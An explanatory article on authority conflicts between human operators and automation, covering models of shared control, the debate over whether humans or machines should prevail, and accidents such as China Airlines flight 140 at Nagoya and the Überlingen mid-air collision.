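# Authority conflicts between people and machines: unplanned takeovers, failed communication and tasks that nobody controls

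## What authority over a task is and how it changes without a plan

Pilots share control of an aircraft with its autopilot, remote operators share control of a robot with its navigation software, and drivers share control of a car with its automation. Engineers call both the person and the machine agents because each can decide and act on the same system. Control normally passes between them according to a plan. When it passes without one, they may work against each other, or each may leave the task to the other. An authority conflict occurs when the agents' claims on something they share, or their beliefs about who controls it, keep at least one of them from achieving its goal.

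*Flight path management occurrence involving a Boeing 737-838, VH-VYE* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau [ATSB], 2015) reconstructs a harmless conflict of this kind on a Qantas flight from Canberra to Brisbane on the evening of 25 February 2013. About 213 km from Brisbane, as the aircraft neared the point where it should begin its descent, the autopilot started to climb. Its approach mode had been armed by mistake since early in the cruise. Because the landing systems at the two airports shared a radio frequency, the autopilot had locked on to Brisbane's glideslope, the beam that marks the descent path to the runway. The atmosphere had bent this beam. The crew disconnected the autopilot and began the descent. They meant to engage it again, but it stayed off, and the aircraft rolled left and drifted off its track. They then engaged it, rejoined the track and landed normally. *Lockheed Model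 L-1011*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts how an autopilot disconnection that the crew did not notice led to the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in the Florida Everglades in 1972.

### Authority, control, ability and responsibility

Everyday speech blurs the differences between authority, control, ability and responsibility. Authority is an agent's right to control something. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence on a situation that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling agent prefers. Control requires ability, because the agent must perceive the situation, select an action and carry it out. Responsibility is being answerable for the result.

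The pilots on the Qantas flight kept both the right and the ability to steer, but for a time they did not, evidently because they thought the autopilot was steering.

A machine can also keep acting on a task after it has lost authority over it. This may have happened on a flight of a BAe ATP, a turboprop airliner, that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated. The cockpit indications seemed to show that the autopilot had disengaged, but the controls still resisted the pilots. The commander took over, pressed and held a button on the control column, felt the controls come free and landed normally. The investigators found no definite cause, but the manufacturer responsible for the autopilot identified a possible way for its servomotors to remain engaged, and so keep acting on the controls, after the autopilot itself had disengaged.

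A person can lose the ability to control a machine without losing the right to control it. When a radio link fails, for example, the remote operator of a vehicle keeps all rights over it but can't exercise them. Responsibility can also remain after ability is lost. Flemisch and colleagues describe a drunk driver who, at the moment of the crash, could neither perceive the danger properly nor avoid it. He is still to blame, because he drank knowing that he would have to drive. Blame for an accident is therefore a poor guide to who was in control during it.

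### Three grades of authority and six states

*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) defines authority as something an agent X has only over a particular resource R and relative to another agent Y. A resource is anything that a task needs and an agent can control. It may be physical, such as a sensor or the energy in a battery, or it may be a piece of information, a constraint, a goal or a task. In the paper's example, a robot that drives to a waypoint needs energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. Losing one of these also affects everything that depends on it.

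An agent X can have three grades of authority over a resource R, relative to another agent Y. With access, X may use R to reach a goal. With pre-emption, X may use R as soon as it needs to, even if it has to take R from Y. With a control guarantee, X can be certain that Y will not be able to take R away once X controls it. Because authority is relative to another agent, an operator may be able to take the steering from a robot but not from her supervisor. When one agent gains authority over R, the other loses some. At the extreme, X has R to itself, and Y cannot use it even when it is idle.

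*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) shows the relation as a diagram with six states, each pairing X's right with Y's.

| X's right / Y's right | What it means for the resource |
|---|---|
| No access / pre-emption | Y has it exclusively. |
| Access / pre-emption | X may use it, but Y can take it at any time and then keep it. |
| Access / access | Whoever has it keeps it until releasing it; the other must wait. |
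| Pre-emption / pre-emption | Either can take it at any time, and neither can be sure of keeping it. |
| Pre-emption / access | Y may use it, but X can take it at any time and then keep it. |
| Pre-emption / no access | X has it exclusively. |

The diagram has no separate state for the control guarantee, because X's control of the resource is guaranteed exactly when Y cannot pre-empt it.

*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes three familiar ways to land an uncrewed aircraft, all of which fit the table. The operator may fly it down by remote control, which leaves the automation without access. The aircraft may land itself without allowing the operator to intervene, which leaves the operator without access. Or it may land itself while the operator keeps a veto and can disconnect the autopilot to finish the landing by hand. With the veto, the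 machine has access and the human has pre-emption, so the agent with less authority is in control as long as all goes well.

In two of the six states, the agents have equal authority. When both have only access, neither can take the resource from the other. Tessier and Dehais call this cooperation, and it is the only state they do not count as a potential conflict. However, an agent with an urgent need must wait for the other to release the resource, and a distracted operator or a faulty program may not do so in time. When both have pre-emption, they can keep taking the resource from each other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais call this competition and describe the resulting behaviour as inefficient or even dangerous.

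Each step in the diagram raises or lowers one agent's right by one grade. The right to pre-empt therefore cannot pass from the human to the machine in one step; the pair must first go through cooperation or competition. Mercier and colleagues give an example in which an operator steering by hand brings a robot too close to an obstacle. The robot gains the right to pre-empt the steering before the operator loses hers, so for a moment either could take it from the other. Lowering the operator's right first would avoid that contest, but for a moment neither could take the steering from the other, and the operator would still have it.

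### Planned and unexpected changes

Many transfers of authority are routine. In the Toulouse group's search missions, a ground robot drove itself until it detected a target, and the interface then prompted the operator to take manual control and identify the target. The mission plan provided for this handover, a transfer that one agent offers and the other accepts.

Mercier and colleagues set against such transfers the changes that nobody expected:

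- The operator takes over a task from the machine because she detects a failure, or for any reason of her own.
- The machine takes over a task from the operator because her action breaks a constraint, for instance by taking an aircraft outside its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly safely) or by steering towards an obstacle.
- The machine takes over because communication with the operator has broken down.
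- No agent has authority any longer, as when an autopilot has disconnected itself and the crew, who are not flying, do not know it.

The last entry is loosely worded. The crew of that aircraft may take the controls whenever they like, so they still have authority. But the task is uncontrolled, which means that it needs control and no agent is controlling it.

According to Mercier and colleagues, the conflicts that follow arise because the plan both agents were following no longer holds, because the operator misunderstands the situation, or for both reasons.

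An unannounced takeover by the operator mainly disrupts the robot's plan. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux*, imagine a robot that is travelling to a point A when its ultrasonic sensors detect an obstacle. It works out a detour, informs the operator and sets off. The operator, whose video camera has a longer range, sees more obstacles ahead and takes over the steering to pass on the other side. Her judgement may be excellent, but until the robot revises its plan, she and the robot are both trying to set the heading. If the link then fails, the robot has to take back control of the heading, and it can do so sensibly only if it has kept its plan up to date with her driving.

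When the machine takes over, the person's plan fails, and she may not notice. Mercier and colleagues tested this with 14 people. While each person was steering a robot by hand to identify a target, the experimenters simulated a battery failure, which made the robot start back to base. The screen showed three signs of the change: the battery icon went from green to orange, the mode label blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and a message announced the return to base. Ten of the 14 did not understand what was happening and kept working on the target, nine of them for 50 seconds. The other four took between 6 and 35 seconds to understand. The robot kept to its return plan and did not take the conflict into account.

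Eye-tracking suggested a difference between the two groups. All four participants who understood had looked at the battery icon and at one or both of the other signs. Two of those who did not understand had looked at the mode label and the return message, but never at the battery icon, which showed why the robot was returning. The group was small, and the experimenters had timed the failure for when participants were concentrating hard, so ten in 14 can't be used to estimate how often operators miss such a change in ordinary work. The result does establish that an operator can look at a screen with three correct indications and still not understand what is happening. Tessier and Dehais, who give the result as 9 participants out of 13, classify the episode as competition because both agents had pre-emption over the robot's navigation and both persisted in using it.

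A broken communication link also prevents the operator from seeing the machine take over, even if the takeover is what the procedures prescribe. Her information about the vehicle becomes more outdated until contact returns. When nobody controls a task, there may be no sign that anything is wrong, because each agent acts consistently with its own information. For example, a crew may leave the flying to an autopilot that is off, and no conflicting command reaches the controls to alert them.

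### Why levels of automation miss these events

The right to decide who lands an aircraft is separate from the right to land it. Saget and colleagues call deciding who does what, or choosing the operating mode, a second level of authority. Under adjustable autonomy, only the human can change how much the machine does by itself, while under adaptive autonomy, only the machine can. Under mixed initiative, both can, and they work together to keep the division of labour that seems best.

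Tessier and Dehais find drawbacks in all of these approaches. Operators of an adaptive machine cannot take over whenever they believe it is misbehaving. With adjustable autonomy, an operator's interventions do not always help, and slow or wrong reactions make performance worse. Mixed initiative looks best to them if designers tune it properly. However, they point to a mixed-initiative model that can detect disagreements between the human and the machine but has no rule for who prevails.

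Designers more often describe a shared task by its level of automation, following the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 for undersea robots. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) grant that the scale gives insight into how operators and machines interact, but they object that designers fix the levels in advance and that roles cannot change within a level. The number of levels is also limited, while missions produce a great variety of situations, and the scales contain no rules for switching between levels. A high level also means little once something basic breaks, because a robot that can analyse and plan but has lost a simple function needs its operator as much as a lower-rated robot does.

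These critics were promoting a rival method, an authority controller that works on single resources, and a scale can be a good label for a system in its normal state. But the unexpected changes happen between normal states. A level records what the designers assigned to each agent. It cannot show that the crew believe the autopilot is on when it is off. It also gives the whole system one rating, even though the machine may have lost authority over the steering but kept it over the brakes.

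### Conflicts over goals, resources and knowledge

In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2012) define two agents as being in conflict only when their actions are incoherent and the incoherence matters, for example to the success of the mission or to safety. They distinguish three classes of conflict and illustrate each with two agents who share control of an aircraft.

A logical conflict is a conflict between agents' goals. For example, an aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent wants to climb to 6,000 feet while the other wants to descend to 2,000. The agents have to find a trade-off, and the conflict may persist only because one of them cannot accept any.

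In a physical conflict, the agents' goals are independent, but there are not enough resources to achieve both. For example, one agent might need thrust to climb at a certain rate while another needs it to turn at a certain rate, and the engines may not deliver enough for both. The remedy is to share the resource more wisely.

Knowledge conflicts are the least visible, since the agents have the same goal. For example, both may be trying to bring the aircraft to 5,000 feet, but one estimates its present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, so one descends while the other climbs. Pizziol and colleagues count conflicts that arise from automation surprises as knowledge conflicts. In an automation surprise, the machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot explain at the time. They also use diagrams called Petri nets to look for knowledge conflicts in a system's design.

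The classes can overlap in practice. In the battery experiment, most of the operators did not know that the battery was failing. This difference in knowledge was behind what looks like a conflict over goals, with the operator focused on the target while the robot was heading to base.

The distinction affects who should hold authority. A priority rule can end a dispute over goals or thrust, because one agent gets its way and the other gives up or waits. In the case of the two altitude estimates, the same rule gives one agent control of the aircraft without establishing whose estimate is right. Priority is then dangerous if it goes to a human who is mistaken or a machine whose sensors are at fault.

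Engineers and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some hold that the human must always be able to take over. Others would let the machine act when the human does not, since some dangers leave a person no time to respond. The Toulouse group would assign authority over each resource separately, to whichever agent the situation calls for. Some designers distrust sudden takeovers and would build systems that never require a person to take control at short notice.

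## The view that the human must always be able to take over

Charles Billings (1991) gave this view its best-known form in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. In 1989 the American airlines' trade association had complained that aviation lacked a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. Billings, a NASA researcher, set out to supply one. He started from the legal premise that the pilot in command bears the ultimate responsibility for a flight's safety and that US regulations grant the pilot almost unlimited authority to meet it.

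Billings concluded that "the human operator must be in command" and derived his other principles from what command requires. Pilots cannot command a flight unless they are involved in it, whether they fly the aircraft themselves or direct the people and machines that do. To be involved, they need information, including about the automation, because it can fail. They can recognise a failure only if they know how the automation normally behaves, so it has to be predictable. Billings also wanted the machines to monitor the pilots, the pilots to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation to have information about what the pilots intend.

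Command in this sense requires knowing what the automation is doing as well as having the right to intervene, since a pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot is failing will not take over. The pilot can be in command without flying by hand. Billings accepted that automation might act by itself in situations defined in advance, provided that the pilot could easily override it. In the Toulouse group's diagram, this is the state in which the human has pre-emption and the machine has access.

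### Why the human should prevail

One argument for this view is that machines act on sensor data and on what their designers foresaw, and either can be wrong. Billings cites the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, where the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. He argues that people can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw on analogies when a problem is new. His example of a failure that nobody had predicted is the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. He also believed that no computer existing in 1991 could cope with such variety in real time, but better machines weaken that argument.

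The argument from responsibility does not depend on how good the machines are. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014), Sidney Dekker, a former research assistant to Billings, recalls how Billings applied it to air traffic control. Under a plan called Free Flight, aircraft would no longer have followed fixed routes. Its supporters admitted that controllers would be unable to detect every conflict between aircraft and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority".

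David Woods, a human-factors researcher at Ohio State University, calls this a double bind, in which the operator must answer for the outcome but lacks the power to change it. It is unfair because the operator takes the blame for the machine's decisions. Billings thought it was also unsafe. He expected people bypassed by the automation to become less involved and so less able to recover when it failed. He also feared that pilots who could not keep track of the automation's independent actions would come to distrust it altogether.

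However, the principle that authority should match responsibility does not establish who should have both. Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, worked out who has authority and who is responsible at each of ten levels of automation. From level 7 upwards, they assign the computer responsibility and nearly all the authority. At level 6, where the computer acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, they hold the human responsible only after a veto.

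A legislature could therefore end the controllers' double bind by no longer holding them responsible. Someone would still have to answer for a collision, presumably the manufacturer or the air traffic service, but its managers would not be at the controls when the machine went wrong. Billings assumed that the pilot was responsible. Before aviation considered any other arrangement, he required designers to prove conclusively that their automation had no inadequacies and would not fail, a standard that hardly any complex system could meet.

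The remaining argument is that an override protects against the designers' own mistakes. Billings describes autopilots that occasionally turned the aircraft away from the runway when they locked on to the radio beam marking the runway's line. A pilot who sees this happen can take over without knowing whether the hardware, the software or the specification is at fault. A second layer of protective software might not help, because its designers may have overlooked the same thing. The usual example is now the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false sensor readings.

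Billings found a milder case in some electronic engine controllers. These controllers cut an engine's power to idle if it ran too fast, even if no other engine was running, and the crew could not disable this function. He called such automation potentially insubordinate.

### How a person takes over

The simplest way to let a pilot take over is a disconnect switch, which is meant to keep the autopilot off the controls until someone engages it again. The switch works only if the autopilot releases the controls, which may not have happened on the BAe ATP flight that the AAIB investigated. The FAA requires airlines to test the disconnect function repeatedly on some Airbus aircraft.

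Other systems let the human take over by applying force to the controls. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the autopilot on the Airbus A300-600 disconnected in most modes when a pilot pushed or pulled the control column with more than 15 kg of force. Light pressure on the throttle levers overrode the automatic thrust, and turning the trim wheel by hand disconnected the automatic trim. This lets pilots take over by doing what they would do anyway, even if they have forgotten that the autopilot is on. But if designers set the force threshold too low, a pilot may disconnect the autopilot by accident, and the crew in the Everglades crash did not notice that theirs had disconnected. A threshold that is too high forces the pilot to struggle with the machine before taking over.

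The parts that carry out an override can fail too. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B2 and B4 Series Airplanes* (2005) required airlines to modify the wiring of a switch in the autopilot of some older A300s. The wires were too short, and a crew who tried to override the autopilot could have lost the aircraft's trim.

Pilots can also override some protective functions by force. With these "soft limits", as Billings calls them, the controls resist when a pilot approaches the edge of the aircraft's safe operating range, but the pilot can push harder and go past it. Some forms of flight-envelope protection instead set hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed. Billings preferred soft limits because pilots sometimes have good reason to go further. In one incident, the pilots of a wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In several others,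 pilots exceeded the legal limits on acceleration, and nearly all of them recovered their aircraft, though with damage. Billings argues that hard limits would have made those manoeuvres impossible.

In trials of experimental uncrewed aircraft, a safety pilot may stand by with a separate control and an exclusion switch, which shuts out the computer's commands. Once the pilot uses the switch, the computer cannot take the controls back, so the two cannot compete for control as they might if each could override the other.

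### China Airlines flight 140

An override can also fail because it covers only part of what the machine controls. On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

Two surfaces on this aircraft's tail raise and lower its nose. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, while the trim system moves the horizontal stabiliser, which is about three times as large. According to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004), the autopilot deflects the elevator, and after a short delay the trim system adjusts the stabiliser to match.

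The 15 kg rule did not apply when the autopilot was in landing mode or in go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away. In these modes the pilot could move the elevator against the autopilot, but the autopilot stayed on and kept control of the stabiliser, however hard the pilot pushed. Airbus had warned in the operating manual that this could leave the elevator and stabiliser working against each other and create a hazard. Its designers had assumed that no crew would push against an engaged autopilot for long.

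Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that the first officer was flying the approach by hand at night when, at about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode and get back down to the path, but go-around mode remained active. The crew then engaged the autopilots, which began to fly a go-around.

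The first officer kept pushing the column forward, as the captain instructed, despite strong resistance. Over about 30 seconds, the trim system drove the stabiliser from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3 degrees, while the elevator pointed the other way. The FAA notes that he tried to relieve the load with the trim switch on his column, but the autopilot was engaged, which disabled both the switch and the audible warning of stabiliser movement. The trim wheels and indicators showed the movement, but they were outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit.

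At about 700 feet the autopilot disengaged, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft had slowed, and at about 570 feet its automatic stall protection increased the thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the added thrust pushed the nose up further. The first officer reported that he could not push the nose down. The captain took over without knowing the position of the stabiliser, found that pushing the control column fully forward was not enough, and decided to go around after all. The extra thrust raised the nose to about 53 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet, stalled and fell.

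Supporters of human authority can point out that the pilots tried to take over in the most natural way, by pushing the column, and that this overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator but not of the stabiliser. The pilots could still have pressed the disconnect button or turned the trim wheel, but they did not understand what the autopilot was doing. The Commission listed this lack of understanding among the causes, along with unclear descriptions in the manual.

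The accident also shows a problem with the rule that the human's command must prevail. The autopilot was carrying out a command from the crew's own lever, while the first officer was giving the opposite command through the column. A designer cannot tell from the rule which of two human inputs expresses what the person wants. If the crew had let the autopilot complete the go-around, the aircraft would probably have climbed away safely.

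### What changed after Nagoya

Crews had fought the autopilot on earlier flights, including an A300 flight in 1985, when the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered, and an approach to Helsinki in 1989. In June 1993, Airbus had already offered a modification that made the autopilot disengage in go-around mode above 400 feet if the force on the column exceeded 15 kg. Airbus classed it as "recommended" rather than mandatory, and China Airlines had put it off until the aircraft next needed maintenance. The first officer was pushing on the column well above 400 feet, so the modified autopilot would have disengaged if he pushed with more than 15 kg of force. The Commission counted both the missing modification and its classification as factors in the accident.

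In August 1994 the French authorities required changes to the flight control computers within 24 months, and the FAA then gave American operators 60 days. China Airlines completed the work on its fleet by September. The Commission went further and said pilots should be able to take control by applying force to the control column at any altitude and in any phase of flight. It also asked Airbus to consider functions that would prevent the stabiliser and elevator from opposing each other, and warnings that would alert pilots directly if they did.

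Nagoya also led the FAA to study other manufacturers' cockpits. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) called for a review of the autopilots on all large airliners to find out whether they could produce hazardous manoeuvres. Its team observed that people readily agree that automation should be human-centred, but find it much harder to agree on how to achieve this. The A300 illustrates the difficulty, since its designers had provided an override and one still crashed at Nagoya.

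### The objection that people fail too

The main objection to this view is that it treats the human as an infallible last resort. An override meant for correcting the machine's mistakes also lets a mistaken pilot overrule the machine when it is right. Billings himself calls human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, and the FAA team reported that crew error was a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of them.

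Billings replies that people are fallible, which is why his principles require machines to monitor them. The automation should warn pilots early when they approach a limit, and question actions that are probably mistakes. For example, crews of twin-engined aircraft had at least twice closed the fuel valves to both engines in flight. Billings would have the machine ask for confirmation before doing this, but leave the decision to the pilot. Dekker recalls that Billings also believed automation relocates human error and changes its nature rather than removing it, and that the human operator is, on balance, an irreplaceable check on the system.

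The accident figures also include the cases in which crews failed but not those in which crews prevented an accident. The FAA team recommended looking for ways to measure errors intercepted and accidents avoided. Without such measurements, the share of accidents due to crew error cannot show whether removing the override would save lives.

The reply is less convincing for emergencies, when a warning or question may come too late or be ignored. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission observed that stress restricts people's thinking and that routine training can only partly prepare crews. Billings's answer was to keep pilots involved throughout the flight so that they are ready when something fails. Experiments are needed to establish how quickly people can take over.

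Pilots' representatives have also stressed the need for information. At a session reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Dave McKenney, director of pilot training programmes at the Air Line Pilots Association, said that the industry had relied on pilots to step in when automation failed. He said pilots needed to know the aircraft's state at all times and be able to predict what the system was doing.

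The view remains influential in robotics. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and put 11 of them in a category for overriding or shutting down the robot. They describe human override as the "final control layer" when automated safeguards fail, and consider the authority to override essential for meeting legal and ethical requirements. Because they included documents of any age, the collection shows what engineers have had to build rather than what experts now believe. The five specialists they interviewed about the scheme questioned its assumption that control runs mainly from human to robot. These specialists described situations of error, uncertainty or time pressure in which the robot must guide or temporarily supersede the human's actions.

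## The view that the machine should act when the human does not

Billings's principle assumes that a person can decide in time. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues that people sometimes can't, and that forbidding the machine to act first may then lead to a preventable accident. In several papers, including *Automation and the cost of authority* (2003), he proposed that when safety is at stake, final authority should pass between people and machines as the situation requires. He calls this situation-adaptive autonomy.

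### Why the machine might have to act first

Some warnings leave very little time to respond. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares several. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach of another aircraft, and they should respond within 5 seconds. A ground proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may leave only a few seconds, and most drivers have far less training than pilots.

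People may also fail to respond when they have time. Tessier and Dehais describe attentional tunnelling, in which operators concentrate so hard on one goal that they miss alarms and displays that contradict it. They cite a report in which French accident investigators attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to this tunnelling.

An overloaded operator may be too busy to ask the machine for help. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. In one laboratory experiment Inagaki reviews, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. In another, automation that started by itself helped more than automation that people had to start, but only when the workload could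 rise abruptly. A third found that people managed their resources more efficiently when they chose when to use the automation. The case for letting the machine start by itself is therefore stronger in emergencies than in ordinary work.

Inagaki's main accident example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew extended the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, to descend faster. They then lost track of their position and flew into a mountainous area. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes were still extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki believes a mechanism that retracted the brakes when the pilot applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash. He can hardly imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and extended speed brakes at the same time.

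Such a mechanism would have helped the pilot do what he was trying to do. Inagaki suggests that operators could approve such life-saving actions in advance. To make these actions less surprising, he and his colleagues added a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer tells the human what it is about to do and then does it without waiting for an answer. However, someone has to think of a contradictory combination of control settings before an accident reveals it, and few combinations are as clearly wrong as full thrust with the speed brakes out.

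### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

Inagaki later worked with Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the two engineers who devised the ten-level scale. Their 2012 paper, *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, uses probabilities to compare a machine that warns a driver with one that acts.

In their first case, the car in front slows sharply and the driver does not brake. The computer first judges whether the traffic is dangerous, and checks whether the driver is braking only if it finds danger. If it concludes that the driver is not braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the emergency brakes. It can be wrong about both the traffic and the driver, but the model treats these two errors as statistically independent and the warning and brakes as reliable.

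Let D be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, N the probability that it recognises that the driver is doing nothing, and W the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. When there is a real danger and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing an accident are:

- with a warning, D × N × W;
- with automatic braking, D × N.

Since W cannot be more than 1, automatic braking is always at least as effective as a warning. For example, if D is 0.95, N is 0.99 and W is 0.7, the warning prevents 66% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

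The computer makes mistakes equally often in both designs. If F is the probability that it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, a driver who rightly does nothing gets a needless warning, or needless braking, with probability F × N. A false warning annoys the driver and reduces trust in the system, but if the car brakes suddenly on a clear road, the car behind may hit it. The computer may also fail to detect that a driver is already braking, but Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare because braking is easy to detect.

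The computer can reduce false alarms by collecting information for longer before it decides. Inagaki and Sheridan note that this delay is a disadvantage for warnings, because it leaves the driver less time to react. A machine that can brake by itself doesn't need to leave the driver that time, so it can wait for stronger evidence.

In the second case, the driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is clear. It can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver needs more force to turn it (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents when the danger is real, but it blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong.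 The computer is also more likely to misjudge the driver here, because an intention is harder to detect than pressure on a brake pedal.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that action by the machine is "effective and indispensable" for preventing accidents in both cases. That it is effective follows almost directly from their assumptions, since their two formulas for braking differ only in that one depends on the driver. The claim that it is indispensable needs more support, because the model leaves out how often an alarm is real and how serious each kind of mistake is, and so cannot show whether automatic braking does more good than harm overall.

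The paper also complicates the argument from responsibility. Billings objected to holding people responsible without giving them authority. Inagaki and Sheridan describe operators who have full authority but too little time to use it, and they doubt that it is wise to blame them for the outcome. They point out that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If that means the human must always be in control, it also rules out automatic emergency braking.

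### What an operator's silence means

Inagaki had already included costs in a model of engine failure during take-off. The standard rule is to abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1, and otherwise to continue. Pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop.

In the model, the engine sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether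 the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

He also found that the pilot could keep authority throughout if the cockpit display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which pilots must interpret differently before and after V1. But in later experiments he ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

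In the take-off model, a pilot's hesitation is a reason to let the computer decide. But in other settings, an operator may do nothing because she has checked the alarm and found it false.

Suppose that an alarm is right 60% of the time, and that an alert operator stays passive in 20% of the cases where action is needed and in 95% of those where it is not. Out of 100 alarms, action is needed in 60, and she stays passive in 12 of them. The other 40 are false, and she stays passive in 38. She is therefore passive 50 times, and action is needed in 12 of those cases, or 24%.

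If we also assume that the machine's action would work and that the operator will not act later, the machine should act only if 0.24 times the harm from a missed action exceeds 0.76 times the harm from a needless one. A missed action therefore has to do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless one.

Now suppose that the operator is probably impaired and stays passive in 80% of the cases that need action. When the operator does nothing, the chance that action is needed rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.38), or 56%, and the threshold falls to 0.8. The machine should now act even if a needless action is slightly worse than a missed one.

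| Operator (illustrative figures) | Passive when action is needed | Passive when it is not | Chance that action is needed after silence | Machine should act if a missed action costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20% | 95% | 24% | 3.2 times a needless one |
| Probably impaired | 80% | 95% | 56% | 0.8 times a needless one |
| Unconscious | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.7 times a needless one |

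An alert operator's silence is evidence that the alarm is false. An unconscious operator would be silent either way, so their silence leaves the chance that the alarm is correct at 60%. A machine that treats all silence alike will therefore intervene too often with alert operators or too rarely with impaired ones.

The operator's state matters most when a needless action would do about as much harm as a failure to act. If braking briefly and harmlessly could prevent a crash, the machine should act in all three rows. If a needless action would shut down a power plant or divert a flight, there is more reason to check whether the operator is alert. The same reasoning applies when a machine asks for approval and receives no answer before a deadline.

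### The collision over Überlingen

People can also act on the wrong instruction. Before the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany, pilots received opposite instructions from a machine and an air traffic controller.

TCAS uses radio signals to find the position and altitude of nearby aircraft. If another aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, it coordinates their advisories so that one climbs and the other descends. At the time, the pilots had to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

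On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at about 36,000 feet. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the controller noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic, and they began to.

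At 21:34:56 UTC, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend. It told the Tupolev's crew to climb. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the controller repeated his instruction to descend 14 seconds after first giving it, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it. The Boeing's pilots followed their own advisory and descended faster when TCAS told them to. They reported the TCAS descent to Zurich at 21:35:19. Thirteen seconds later the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

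The BFU named both the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as immediate causes. It also found that the international and national TCAS rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article from an aviation company, adds that the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which crews could take to mean that the controller came first.

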